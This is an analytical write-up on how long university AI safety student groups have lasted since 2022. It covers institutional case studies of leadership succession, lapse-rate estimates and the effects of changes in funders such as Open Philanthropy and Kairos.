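| Cambridge | EA Cambridge | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | New name | Directory |
| MIT | EA at MIT; AI Safety at MIT | MIT AI Alignment | New name | Directory |
| Harvard | EA at Harvard | AI Safety Student Team | New name | AISST |
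| Georgia Tech | EA at Georgia Tech | AI Safety Initiative | New name | Georgia Tech |
| Northwestern | EA Northwestern | Northwestern AI Safety | New name | Directory |
| Columbia | Columbia EA | Columbia AI Alignment Club | New name | CAIAC |
| Georgetown | EA Georgetown | Georgetown AI Association | New name | Directory |
| UC Berkeley | EA at UC Berkeley | Berkeley AI Safety Initiative | New name | Directory |
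| Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Stanford AI Alignment | New name | Directory |
| UCLA | UCLA EA | AI Safety at UCLA | New name | Directory |
| Virginia | EA at the University of Virginia | Virginia AI Security Initiative | Restarted | VAISI |
| New York University | EA NYU | None | No group | Chin and Rodskog |
| Warwick | EA Warwick | Unknown | No sign found | Not in directory |
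| Mila (Montreal) | AI Safety at Mila | Unknown | No sign found | Not in directory |
| London School of Economics | LSE EA | Unknown | No sign found | Not in directory |
| Imperial College London | Imperial EA | Unknown | No sign found | Not in directory |

Eleven of the 17 institutions had an active group in 2026 with no known gap. The directory lists eight of these groups as "very active" and the other three, at Northwestern, Georgetown and Stanford, as "active". That is a good record for clubs whose undergraduate members from 2022 have almost all graduated.

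It is less clear how many of the eleven are the same group as in 2022. Oxford's and Georgia Tech's histories are fairly well known. Stanford AI Alignment already existed in 2022 and was planning coworking sessions, so it didn't replace a group that had disappeared. For Northwestern, Georgetown and UCLA, the evidence shows only that a group existed at both dates. One of them could have lapsed in 2023 and been restarted by a new founder in 2025, as Virginia's was, and the table wouldn't show it.

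At least four of the eleven (Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT) have had salaried staff, which fits the view that paid organizers keep groups going. But four groups picked at random from the 17 would all be among these eleven about 14% of the time, so the pattern could be due to chance. Funders may also have picked groups that would have lasted anyway.

### Virginia

Chin first came across EA and AI safety in the summer of 2025. He founded VAISI the following year, his last at Virginia, and "played a small part in reviving" the EA group. The EA group must therefore have stopped sometime after 2022. There is no public explanation for the lapse, so it doesn't support any of the four views.

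The restart is more informative. Chin went from knowing nothing about AI safety to founding a group within a year, which supports the Seeding Initiative's belief that capable founders can be found. Chin now co-leads the Initiative, so he is likely to share that belief. Outside help may have played a part. In October 2025 he attended a Boston workshop run by the Global Challenges Project, which encourages people to move into work on catastrophic risks, but it is unclear whether he had already started the group by then.

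A founder in their final year has at most about nine months to find a successor, less than the 12 to 18 months Azevedo recommends. VAISI nevertheless prepared for the start of the next autumn term. It advertised a meeting with dinner for August 26, 2026, and took applications until September 6 for two introductory courses, one on AI safety and one on AI policy.

It is unclear who that was. VAISI's home page lists no leaders, and Chin may still have been helping from elsewhere. If students had fully taken over, Virginia would be a modest counterexample to the claim that succession needs more than a year. But one autumn is a short test, and the group hasn't yet had to replace its founder's successors.

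The directory didn't list VAISI in March 2026, even though Chin founded it during that academic year. The four institutions in the table with no sign of a group may therefore have one that the directory doesn't list.

### New York University

NYU had an EA group with AI safety activities in 2022. By July 2026, the university was on Chin and Rodskog's list of universities without an AI safety group, and the directory doesn't list one there either. So it is fairly safe to say that NYU had no visible AI safety group in mid-2026.

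It is much harder to say what ended. EA NYU may have closed, or it may have carried on and dropped its AI safety course, perhaps because the one person who could teach it had left. In the second case, no club lapsed. The course could have stopped in 2023 or in 2026, and a short-lived AI safety group could have existed in between.

NYU therefore doesn't support any of the four views. It counts as a lapse in the calculations below because AI safety activities for students stopped there, which is what matters to a student looking for a course.

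### The four institutions with no sign of a group

Warwick, the London School of Economics, Imperial and Mila are outside the United States, and Chin and Rodskog's list covers only American universities, so the directory is the only check on these four. The directory missed Virginia's group, so any of the four could have an active group.

Imperial's group would be the most surprising one to have lapsed. In early 2022 the university's EA group held a weekly discussion of AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing. It also gave away more than a hundred books, ran a research retreat for 11 members and hosted speakers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Few groups were doing more. If it did lapse, neither a year of so much activity nor having doctoral students as members was enough to keep it going.

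Students at Imperial and LSE may also have joined a group that serves the whole city. The directory lists AI Safety London as very active, but a similar organization, Safe AI London, as inactive. Montreal has both a student group at McGill and a general AI safety meetup. A city group doesn't lose all its members to graduation, so joining one could be a sensible outcome for students whose campus group has lapsed.

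### How often groups lapse

At least two of the 17 institutions, Virginia and NYU, had a break in their AI safety activities between mid-2022 and mid-2026. If the four institutions with no sign of a group also lost theirs, the total is six. So between 12% and 35% of the groups lapsed over the four years, or between 3% and 10% a year.

These figures come from a sample so small that one group changes the four-year figure by six percentage points. Finding an active group at Warwick, for example, would lower the upper figure from 35% to 29%.

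The range is probably also too low, partly because nobody has checked whether groups lapsed and restarted in between. If 20% of active groups lapsed each year, and each lapsed group had a 50% chance of restarting in any year, about 72% of the universities would have an active group after four years. That is close to the 12 out of 17 in the table, but only about 41% of the original groups would have run without a break. The table would look about the same if groups lapsed much less often and almost never restarted.

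Such a gap can be easy to miss. At Penn, for example, someone who looked in autumn 2024 and again in autumn 2026 would find an AI safety group both times and might well assume it was the same one.

The groups on the 2022 list were also unusually strong. They had started early and were running substantial programs, mostly at famous universities. Newer and smaller groups probably lapse more often, and the list leaves out the dozen or so groups that appeared later in 2022. Penn's group, the clearest example of a lapse, isn't on the list.

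Ten of the 11 American universities on the list had an AI safety group in autumn 2026, counting Virginia's new one, compared with 37 of the top 100 American universities. This may be because groups tend to last, or to leave behind enough interest for somebody to start another. But large computer science departments and attention from funders would also make a university more likely to have a group both in 2022 and now. Outside the United States, the table shows groups at only two of six institutions, probably in part because the sources cover other countries poorly.

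A lapse rate of 5–20% a year seems a reasonable guess for groups that have already run a course or two. The lower end assumes that most of the four unknown groups are still running, and the upper end allows for hidden gaps and for groups weaker than those on the list. The rate could be much higher for groups in their first year, but nobody has published figures.

The growth of Kairos's programs doesn't show how often groups lapse either. If 15 of 100 groups lapse in a year and 20 new ones start, the total still rises by five.

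### The comparison with effective altruism groups

EA groups are the groups most similar to AI safety groups that anyone has counted systematically. In CEA's 2022 census, 299 EA groups said they were active, including 150 university groups and 25 that served both a university and a city. CEA estimated that another 63 active groups hadn't answered, so there were probably close to 200 university groups.

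There has been no comparable count since. In 2026 an organizer counted 284 EA groups of all kinds on the EA Forum's register, *All Groups*, and guessed that fewer than 100 were active university groups. A CEA staff member who had estimated perhaps a couple of hundred agreed that their own figure was probably too high. The register is a poor guide to activity because it includes the Würzburg AI safety group, which the directory marks inactive, and leaves out groups that never registered.

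If the number of university EA groups fell from 200 to 100 between the end of 2022 and the second half of 2026, it declined by about 17% a year. If it fell only to 150, it declined by between 7% and 8% a year. New groups also started during those years, so existing groups must have lapsed faster than these net rates.

Other numbers suggest a smaller decline. CEA's support program accepted 66 university groups in autumn 2024 and had 72 in 2026, when it was still interviewing more organizers. If the movement were losing half its student groups, fewer might apply for support. But CEA may have reached a larger share of the groups that remained, and many of the 72 may not have existed two years earlier.

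EA groups also had problems that AI safety groups largely avoided. Longterm Wiki's *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?* preserves a forum thread about the period after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to EA causes. In it, James Herbert reported that about 291 students finished an introductory EA course at a Dutch university in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organizers had told him there was far less interest in EA programs but a lot in AI safety ones.

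Those figures count students, not groups, and come from one country. But they and the new names in the table both suggest that some of the decline in EA groups was a move to AI safety groups. The EA figures therefore probably overstate how often AI safety groups lapse, though they make it more believable that the rate is well above zero.

### Why lapsed groups are hard to see

Few lapsed groups publish an account of how they ended. The last leader has usually graduated or started a job, may feel embarrassed, and has no members left to write for. Leaders of successful groups have more reason to write, because a retrospective can attract members and funders and help other organizers.

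This produces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose 30 of 100 groups lapse over four years, and one in five surviving groups publishes an account but only one in 30 lapsed groups does. A reader would find 14 accounts from surviving groups and one from a lapsed group, and might conclude that about 7% of groups lapse, when the true figure is 30%.

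The lapses described above became known mostly by accident. Penn's is known because two students wanted help with a restart, Virginia's because its new founder mentioned it briefly in a forum profile, and NYU's because someone made a list of places to recruit. Uppsala's directory entry happens to include a reason for the lapse. A group that closed at a university where nobody has tried to restart it may have left no public record.

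The bias also affects what people believe about why groups lapse. A student who restarts a group sees that the passwords are missing, but usually can't tell whether the last leader ran out of money, took a job or spent a year looking for a successor. Accounts from these students will tend to make poor handover look important, whatever ended the group.

Lists of what successful groups do have a similar weakness, since lapsed groups may have done the same things. SafeAI@Penn lapsed even though it had a website, a newsletter, well-known speakers, published research and an organizer in a lower year. If it had survived, its leaders could reasonably have credited each of these.

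## Groups that outlived their founders

The AI safety groups at Georgia Tech, Oxford and the University of British Columbia all kept running after their founders left. Accounts from people who led them are much fuller than anything from Penn, but they still leave out important events. Georgia Tech's organizers, for instance, explain in detail how they recruit but not how the founder handed over the group.

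### Georgia Tech

Students started an EA group at Georgia Tech in August 2021, and from February to April 2022 it ran an AI safety course for 33 people. The organizers advertised heavily, especially on university mailing lists, and gave a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 30 of the 33 had never been involved with the EA group. The organizers counted about 15 who planned to work in AI safety afterwards.

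The AI Safety Initiative started the same year. Georgia Tech credits Gaurav Sett with founding it, but it is unclear how many of the 15 people from the EA group's course joined. If even five did, Sett had more help at the start than most founders get.

Sett earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Georgia Tech and is now a doctoral student at RAND, a policy research organization (RAND, *Gaurav Sett*). There is no public account of who took over the group or what Sett had prepared. The master's degree may have helped the group last if it kept Sett on campus while other people learned to run it.

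By 2024–25 Yixiong Hao was co-director of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative and Parv Mahajan led "collaborative initiatives", with nine other people on the team. A year later Hao was still co-director, now alongside Rocio Perales Valdes, a second-year student. The group's July 2026 retrospective lists nine authors, at least four of whom (Hao, Mahajan, Alec Harris and Eyas Ayesh) seem to have been on the 2024–25 team. So the group did not have to replace everyone at once between those two years.

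The group did lose Mahajan, who took a research fellowship before moving to METR, according to METR's *Parv Mahajan*. Losing him was less of a test than losing a director, because he had run one part of the group's work and Hao stayed. Mahajan also helped write the retrospective. Another Georgia Tech graduate at METR, Rae She, came back to speak at the group's first meeting of autumn 2025, which 52 people attended, according to Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's *GT AISI Kickoff + METR Presentation*. People who leave for safety jobs can evidently still help a group recruit.

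The bigger test will probably come in 2027. Hao was in his third year in April 2026, so if his course lasts four years, he has one year left. Perales Valdes is a year behind him and could lead for a year after he leaves.

### How Georgia Tech recruits organizers

Nearly everyone joins through the introductory fellowship, whose sections meet for ninety minutes a week. Every semester the group sends a call for organizers to the most promising people who have finished the fellowship, so a team that loses someone in December can look for a replacement in the spring. Yixiong and Parv write that this lets the group "snowball" its capacity, presumably because more organizers can lead more sections, which produce more organizers.

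They particularly want first-years in the course, because first-years often haven't decided what to do and so are easier to interest in an unfamiliar subject. Yixiong and Parv recommend looking for them at the first club fair of the year. Ishan Khire is the best-documented case of a first-year who stayed. Khire went to one general meeting, enrolled in the fellowship, and is the first author listed on the 2026 retrospective.

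The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative gives new organizers a two-week work trial. The group says students in its research projects found it easy to agree to a project and then do little work on it. A trial can reveal the same habit in an organizer before anyone depends on them.

New organizers talk to their experienced partners for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two, for a total of about two to seven and a half hours over a fifteen-week semester. Newer organizers also do much of the routine work, such as the finance spreadsheets and the fellowship applications. This is mainly meant to save experienced organizers' time, but it also teaches several people the jobs that new leaders often find hardest to learn.

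Finally, Yixiong and Parv recommend transition documents, including how-to guides for repeated tasks, a directory of contacts, and public posts on lessons too general for a guide. They argue that a group will probably achieve more after its current leaders leave than it did under them. If so, an hour spent writing a guide in April may be worth more than an hour on another event.

### The arithmetic of the pipeline

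In 2024–25 the fellowship had 16 sections of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 places. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of fellows become engaged members, so that year's fellowship produced at most about 19 to 26 engaged members. They also estimate that more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members are past fellows.

These two estimates are compatible. Almost everyone who runs the group has taken the course, but most people who take the course never become involved. Organizers who expect most fellows to stay will be disappointed, but if they cancel the course because so few do, the group will lose nearly all its future leaders.

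For a group of Georgia Tech's size, 20% is enough to refill its board. A ten-member board that loses between a third and a half of its members each year needs three to five replacements. With 19 to 26 newly engaged members, the group has roughly four to nine candidates for each vacancy, although some of them won't want to organize.

At the same rate, a small group with one section of seven students would gain at most about one engaged member a year. If that person prefers research to organizing or is about to graduate, nobody is left to take over. The rate might be higher in small groups, where an organizer has more time for each fellow, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

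The course has grown since then. In 2025–26 the group accepted about 169 people over two semesters, counting its technical and policy courses separately. By the end, the technical sections had shrunk to about half their original size and the policy sections to about 85%, so roughly 100 people were still attending.

Many of the 169 were unlikely to become long-serving organizers:

- 75 took the course online.
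- 27 were not students.
- 52 were master's students.

Some people belong to more than one of these categories. Only 70 were undergraduates. The group accepted 23 of 86 undergraduate applications in autumn (27%) and 47 of 65 in spring (72%). The low autumn rate is awkward for a group that wants first-years, because they look for clubs in autumn. However, the figures don't separate first-years from other undergraduates, and some applicants rejected in autumn may have reapplied in spring.

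The group could not admit everyone it wanted in autumn, and it now advises other groups to run more courses if they have promising applicants. More courses require more discussion leaders, and Yixiong and Parv consider a stipend a worthwhile way to attract qualified ones, which suggests that the group had paid some. The group's organizers were volunteers, but the course they came from may have depended partly on paying its discussion leaders.

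About 40 people joined a more demanding program, in which groups worked through a machine learning curriculum mostly on their own. Only two of those people still work with the AI Safety Initiative, which has ended the program.

Personal contact also matters more than the pipeline suggests, as Mahajan's dinner with Hao showed. Andrew, another organizer, joined through a friendship with Hao and a conversation over pizza with Ayush, also an organizer. Together, the leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people, or about 60 in a fifteen-week semester. This habit can easily lapse when the people who have it graduate, and a transition document can do little more than recommend it.

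The pipeline also probably doesn't explain how the group survived Sett's departure. The account of 2024–25 describes the calls for organizers and recommends transition documents, but the pairing and the work trial appear only in the account of 2025–26. If the group introduced these two practices that year, Sett had already left and other people had taken over. The practices may still help the group survive Hao's departure.

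### Oxford

Oxford's group has changed leaders more often than Georgia Tech's, with much less evidence of a plan. It began in January 2022 as the OxAI Safety Hub, inside a student AI society. Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 to support it. The founders soon drew between 24 and 73 people to each of nine speaker events, according to *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*.

The founders also wrote a longer public document about their methods, but later made it private because their thinking had changed. They offered to answer questions by email. Even a well-documented group can leave its successors a plan that its founders no longer recommend.

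A student who later led the group for a year mostly continued the previous year's plan, partly because it was easier and partly because smarter people seemed to have worked it out already. The student came to think this was a mistake, because planning something new would have made the group feel more like their own and given them more motivation to run it.

Most of the group's members preferred research to organizing and thought research had higher status. The student who became its leader was already busy and stressed and did not feel suited to the job, but took it because it seemed nobody else would.

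The rest of the team probably kept the group going that year. The former leader thinks its biggest successes came from other people who each took charge of one activity they loved. The leader tended to do the duller jobs, such as putting up posters and setting up rooms. A group arranged like this can probably manage with a reluctant leader for a while, but it is not obvious who would have done those jobs if the leader had quit in the middle of the year.

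The former leader says the handover went very well and attributes this to luck. I find this more convincing than most explanations of success, because people seldom play down their own part in something that worked. They wish the group had started looking a year earlier for people who enjoy organizing. The account doesn't include the year or the successor's name, but the group still belonged to the AI society at the time, so the former leader's year in charge began before summer 2024.

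Nick Marsh and Gracie Green co-founded the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) that summer. By the following spring or summer, neither was running it, and Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate, was president. The committee page from that time lists Green as a previous member. According to OAISI, Marsh was on leave from a degree to work at AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, but the page still lists him as an adviser. It doesn't show how much advising he did.

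In the next academic year, James Lester became president and Selva-Radov moved to an advisory role. Lester had already helped run the introductory AI safety courses as a committee member. This handover was close to what CEA's research recommends.

Oxford can also recruit some organizers who already know the field when they arrive, while Georgia Tech has to develop nearly all of its organizers through its fellowship. Lester had learned about AI safety as an undergraduate at Cambridge. Arjun Khandelwal, who was on the Oxford committee as a first-year undergraduate, had already done contract work for METR. Few universities have this advantage, and a group elsewhere wouldn't gain it by copying what Oxford does.

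The handover from Selva-Radov to Lester had an obvious weakness, since it doesn't appear to have brought in any new students. Four of the five people on the 2025–26 page had been on the earlier one, and the fifth was the paid program manager. Selva-Radov was in the last year of a three-year degree, and an Oxford master's degree like Lester's normally takes two years. Louis Thomson, another committee member, had already graduated. By autumn 2026, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a doctoral student, may have been the only one of the four still studying at Oxford.

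The committee page is therefore good evidence of continuity from one year to the next, but it also shows how a stable team can leave together. The program manager could have kept the group running through the summer of 2026 while it found new students. It is unclear who has led the group since then.

Oxford's group held a two-week machine learning course from June 30 to July 11, 2025, and planned to resume its Thursday project evenings in the autumn, according to OAISI. When a group stays active over the summer, new leaders who start in October have less to rebuild.

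### British Columbia

The University of British Columbia's group had the least time to prepare. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, decided to start it after a workshop in May 2024, when each had one year of university left. They hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety.

The founders had a team of four before the group's first public event, which drew more than 50 people. Three attendees offered to help, and two became core members. The founders think seeing a well-run event persuaded capable people to join. By the end of the academic year, the team had twelve members.

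In the second semester, Lucy went to London for the Pivotal Fellowship, where people work on AI safety full-time. The rest of the team took on more work, and each of the group's programs got its own leader. This went well because most members were organized and needed little supervision. The founders cite it as a reason to apply for such opportunities. It was probably also the best preparation their successors got, because the team spent several months working without one founder while the other was still there to help.

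Succession was still hard. Only one of the founders' autumn students had wanted to lead a section, so even with a team of twelve, the founders may have had few possible successors. They don't say how many people they approached or how many refused.

The founders found successors before leaving for direct work. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* includes the successors' own plans for the following year, among them a project in every course and monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work on AI safety. This is a good sign, because successors who make their own plans are less likely to have accepted the role just to be polite.

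The group was active the following autumn. UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025) announced a new reading group for technical papers, which first met on September 24 with 15 people. Ten came to the sixth session, according to UBC AI Safety. Attendance was more uneven at the policy reading group, which had averaged about five people under the founders. Its third session, UBC AI Safety's *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drew 14 people, but the sixth, UBC AI Safety's *Governing AI Beyond the West* (2025), drew two. These counts come from online registration pages, so they may leave out people who came without registering.

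The group recovered after a meeting of only two people. In early 2026, 14 people attended a session on sexual images generated by Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to UBC AI Safety's *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm*. The session was in the same library room as the sixth technical session. The founders had struggled all year to find rooms, so their successors may have solved at least that problem.

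The group therefore outlasted its founders by at least several months. The session on Grok is the latest one with a clear public record, so it is unknown whether the group is still active in December 2026. University records won't show this either if the group has kept to its founders' decision not to register as an official club. It is also unclear whether the successors ran the introductory course. If they held only reading groups, they may have had trouble finding the next leaders, because people who come to a drop-in discussion are less committed than people who apply for a course.

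### What the three groups have in common

The table compares the groups on the features that their leaders emphasize and on some that they mention only in passing.

| | Georgia Tech | Oxford | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of team | 11 in 2024–25 | 6 in 2024–25, including an adviser | 12 in 2024–25 |
| People in charge of single programs | Yes | Yes, to some extent | Yes, from the second semester |
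| Search for new organizers | Every semester | Late, according to a former leader | During the founders' only year |
| Former leaders still involved | Mahajan helped write the retrospective | Marsh and Selva-Radov as advisers | Unknown |
| Leaders who left for AI safety work | Mahajan | Marsh | Both founders |
| Money from Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups had a team of some size, and in each one people other than the leader ran whole programs. This is the most plausible of the three explanations for why they survived, because when one person leaves, the others can keep the reading group or the course going while they decide who should lead. Running a program also lets members find out whether they like organizing before they have to run everything.

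The groups differ much more in how well they prepared. Georgia Tech looks for organizers twice a year, while one of Oxford's handovers succeeded mostly by luck, according to the person who handed over. So a handover can succeed without careful preparation, although a group that relies on luck every year will probably have one fail eventually. A group can also survive losing some of its leaders to safety jobs, as all three did.

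These features did not necessarily cause the groups to survive. Survivorship bias affects this comparison too, and most of the accounts come from people explaining their own success. The Georgia Tech organizers call 2025–26 an "outlier year" for placing members in AI safety roles, so their methods may work less well in an ordinary year.

Three groups will also share some features by chance. If half of all groups, lapsed or not, have a particular feature, three groups picked at random will all have it one time in eight. Someone who compared ten such features, each independent of the others, would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that all three groups shared.

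Strong student interest may explain both why a group has a large team and why it survives. The University of British Columbia has more than 60,000 students and a strong computer science department, and the founders think the growing popularity of chatbots also helped. That much interest makes it easier to build a team of twelve and to replace leaders. A founder at a small college could plan to divide the work the same way but have nobody to take it on.

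The Georgia Tech group could test part of its explanation with fairly little effort by comparing organizers who joined before and after it introduced the work trial and the pairing. If these practices help, those who joined after should be more likely to remain a year later. The comparison would cover perhaps a dozen people from each period, and other things will have changed in the meantime, but it would include the organizers who left as well as those who stayed to write the retrospective.

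## Whether funding cuts closed groups

The groups at Georgia Tech, Oxford and British Columbia all received money from Open Philanthropy, and all three were still active in autumn 2025, after Open Philanthropy had stopped paying undergraduates to organize. Other groups may have depended on that pay much more. There have also been other changes since 2022 in who funds student groups and what the money covers.

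### The collapse of FTX

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable foundation stopped making grants. The foundation's Future Fund had given CEA $13.9 million, according to Fortune (2022), so the collapse could have affected student groups through CEA's support programs. But by then, most groups that wanted their own grant were probably applying to Open Philanthropy.

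That was because the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, had stopped taking applications from nearly all university groups three months earlier, in August 2022, and directed them to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship. The Infrastructure Fund was short of staff and thought a funder with more time for student groups should make these decisions. It had accepted just under 85% of university groups, compared with about 68% at Open Philanthropy. If the same groups applied, Open Philanthropy would refuse about one in five of those the Infrastructure Fund would have accepted. The Infrastructure Fund recognized that when one funder makes most of the decisions, its mistakes affect many groups at once.

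In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of EA. It had no money in FTX, but its own capital had fallen and it expected to have to consider many more requests. It honored existing grants and could still make small, urgent ones. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, including those who had expected the money through another organization (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). The pause ended around the end of December. A group with a grant for the whole academic year had no reason to notice it, but one that applied in November for spring funding might have had to wait.

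After the pause, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for new grants. Karnofsky (2023) explains in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that it ranked its grants of the previous 18 months and worked out how many it could afford to repeat. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would still qualify. Another 30% had gone to grants that might qualify, for example if they took little time to investigate. That condition could have hurt student groups, whose grants are small and need a lot of staff time, but their ranking is not public. The fellowship continued for two more years.

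FTX could also have damaged groups' reputations. In May 2023, CEA asked some university organizers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, both to say they hadn't seen any effect. In a separate survey, 13 of 233 students who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or its founder. One EA organizer said another club pulled out of a joint event because its members had concerns about EA, but the organizer never learned what those concerns were.

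This is fairly good evidence that FTX did not turn most students against the groups. It is weaker evidence that no group closed, because CEA could only ask organizers whose groups still existed. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI safety group closing because of FTX.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

Open Philanthropy made its next change more for policy reasons than for lack of money. On December 10, 2024, it announced that it would stop accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of the month. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called the decision difficult because organizers had reported that stipends helped them. But some students disapproved of the stipends, and undergraduates in other fields are rarely paid for part-time organizing. Rose thought organizers already had enough unusual ideas to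 explain without also defending their pay. Habryka, who criticized the decision, replied that Open Philanthropy's staff had long considered university groups among their most cost-effective grants.

AI safety groups could still get money for expenses, graduate student organizers' time and full-time staff who weren't students. The announcement originally left out the exception for graduate students, and Rose corrected it six weeks later, on January 21, 2025. Until then, doctoral students who ran groups had reason to believe that Open Philanthropy was ending their stipends too.

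Undergraduates had three weeks to apply before the deadline. Open Philanthropy expected most of these last stipends to run until the end of the academic year and was unlikely to pay any student past the summer of 2025, though the correction added an exception for graduates. Most paid undergraduates could therefore finish the year on the old terms. Handing over was harder because a leader who had earned $21 to $27 an hour now had to find someone to do the same work without pay.

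A group that lost its stipends but kept its funding for expenses could lose most of its budget. At those rates, three undergraduates who each worked ten hours a week for two fifteen-week semesters would have received a total of $18,900 to $24,300 a year in stipends. According to Open Philanthropy, groups in early 2025 commonly requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses.

### The transfer of EA groups to CEA

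Under the same announcement, funding for EA groups moved from Open Philanthropy to CEA, because Open Philanthropy wanted to hand over small-grant programs that took a lot of staff time and CEA already trained and mentored EA organizers. CEA told organizers what it would and would not fund (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024). The table compares the two kinds of group from January 2025.

| | AI safety groups | EA groups |
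|---|---|---|
| Food, events and retreats | Open Philanthropy | CEA, which sets amounts for particular expenses |
| Undergraduates' time | No new stipends | No new stipends |
| Part-time graduate students' time | Stipends | No new stipends |
| Full-time organizers | Open Philanthropy | CEA, which was paying two |

EA groups lost more from the funding cuts than AI safety groups did, so an EA group that closed in 2025 is poor evidence of how the cuts affected AI safety groups, particularly those run by graduate students. CEA said it might offer part-time pay again but did not yet have the staff to do so.

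There is also little sign that the transfer closed many EA groups. CEA's support program had slightly more groups in 2026 than in autumn 2024, although some may have been new.

### The move to Kairos

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed what remained of its university program and gave Kairos responsibility for funding most AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy said it had previously lacked a clear candidate to take over this work, and that organizers benefited from more active support than it had been able to provide. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed.

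This was more a change of funder than a cut. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) promised about the same level of funding as before and a similar standard for getting it. Selected graduate students could still receive stipends, but Kairos had not decided how to pay them. It thought the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative might hire them as contractors or employees.

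Kairos announced the program on July 22 and closed applications on August 6, which gave organizers 15 days to apply in the middle of summer, when most student groups are dormant. Experienced organizers who wanted money without mentoring could apply all year. It is unclear what happened to groups whose applications to Open Philanthropy were still pending.

### The $50 million grant

In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos calls this one of the funder's largest commitments to bringing people into AI safety. Most of the money is for Kairos's research mentoring, workshops and several new projects, rather than for student groups.

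Kairos's budget for supporting groups was $9.5 million over the same two years ($4.75 million a year), or 19% of the total if it all comes from this grant. The University Organizer Fellowship recommended about $5.9 million in roughly its first two years, or a little under $3 million a year, and that included EA groups. So AI safety groups probably have more money available than they used to, even after the cuts, though Kairos's budget may also have to pay for its own staff and regional organizers.

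The new money has not brought back undergraduate stipends, and it came too late to save a group that lapsed in 2025.

### When and where groups should have lapsed

If ending stipends closed AI safety groups, more of them should have lapsed after the end of 2024 than before, and the increase should have been largest among groups with paid undergraduates. Most of the last stipends ran until summer 2025, so the clearest sign would be groups that met that spring and didn't return in the autumn.

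The last recorded activity of Penn's AI safety group came 20 days after the announcement, on December 30, 2024, but the timing may be a coincidence. An undergraduate already receiving a stipend would normally have kept it that spring. The announcement could have discouraged a potential successor, but it is unknown whether anyone in the group ever had a stipend. The group's last update was about an organizer joining xAI, which could explain the end of activity at least as well.

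Penn is also the only lapsed AI safety group with a known date of last activity. NYU's AI safety activities could have ended at any time between 2022 and mid-2026, and the directory doesn't give dates for the groups it marks inactive. These gaps make it impossible to tell whether lapses became more common after 2024.

Open Philanthropy published a list of places where it had supported organizers between 2022 and April 2024, which allows a rough check of whether funded groups lapsed more often. Of the 17 institutions with AI safety activities in mid-2022, 11 had an active group in 2026 and no known gap. Nine of those 11 (82%) are on the list. The other six either had a gap or show no sign of a group in 2026, and four of them (67%) are on the list. Funded places were therefore no more likely to lose their groups.

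The comparison is weak because it covers so few institutions, and the list combines EA and AI safety groups. The list also doesn't show who received stipends. MIT, for example, isn't on it, although its group had plenty of support through CBAI.

Even a complete count of lapses might not show the effect of funding cuts. Suppose there are 100 groups, 40 of them with paid undergraduates, and 10% of all groups lapse in a normal year. If losing stipends doubled the rate among those 40, the expected total would rise from 10 to 14. The total commonly varies by about three in either direction by chance, so 14 could just be a bad year. Comparing the 40 groups that lost stipends, with 8 expected lapses, to the other 60, with 6, would be more informative.

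Coefficient Giving may be able to make an even better comparison, because the policy treated undergraduates and graduates differently. If, for example, the lapse rate rose by ten percentage points among groups with paid undergraduates but only two among groups with paid graduates, the loss of stipends would be a likely reason for the difference. Comparing changes in the lapse rate would also account for doctoral students usually staying longer. Nobody seems to have published such figures.

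### What organizers have said

In December 2024, an EA organizer feared that some groups would cease to exist without grants. Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that stipends probably determined whether some people organized at all, but didn't know how many. Another commenter guessed that few organizers depended on the money. Someone else had seen many students leave unpaid committees, some for lack of time, and suspected that paid jobs were often the reason. None of them reported a group that had closed.

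No AI safety student group appears to have publicly named money as its reason for stopping, but hardly any lapsed groups explain why they stopped, which makes this weaker evidence. The reason given for Uppsala's lapse, the organizer's lack of time, doesn't rule out money as a factor.

Organizations with staff have been more open about whether lack of funding closed them. Arkose, a nonprofit that helped experienced machine learning professionals move into safety research, closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had held one-to-one calls with 311 people in about a year and a half. The leader of AI Safety Support said in comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the organization had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, to decide on an application. The leader had also burned out and no longer wanted to run the organization even with full funding.

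These two cases show that a lack of money can close an organization that helps people enter AI safety. Both organizations were outside universities, so the cases don't show that the same is true of student groups. Most student groups have no salaries to pay and can carry on much longer without a grant.

### Growth after the stipends ended

Undergraduate stipends do not seem to have been essential to most groups. If they had been, the number of groups should have fallen in 2025–26, but Pathfinder kept growing and by 2026 had more than 100 organizers a semester. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative had its best year for placing members, with more than 15 moving into AI safety roles by its own count. British Columbia's group continued under new leaders.

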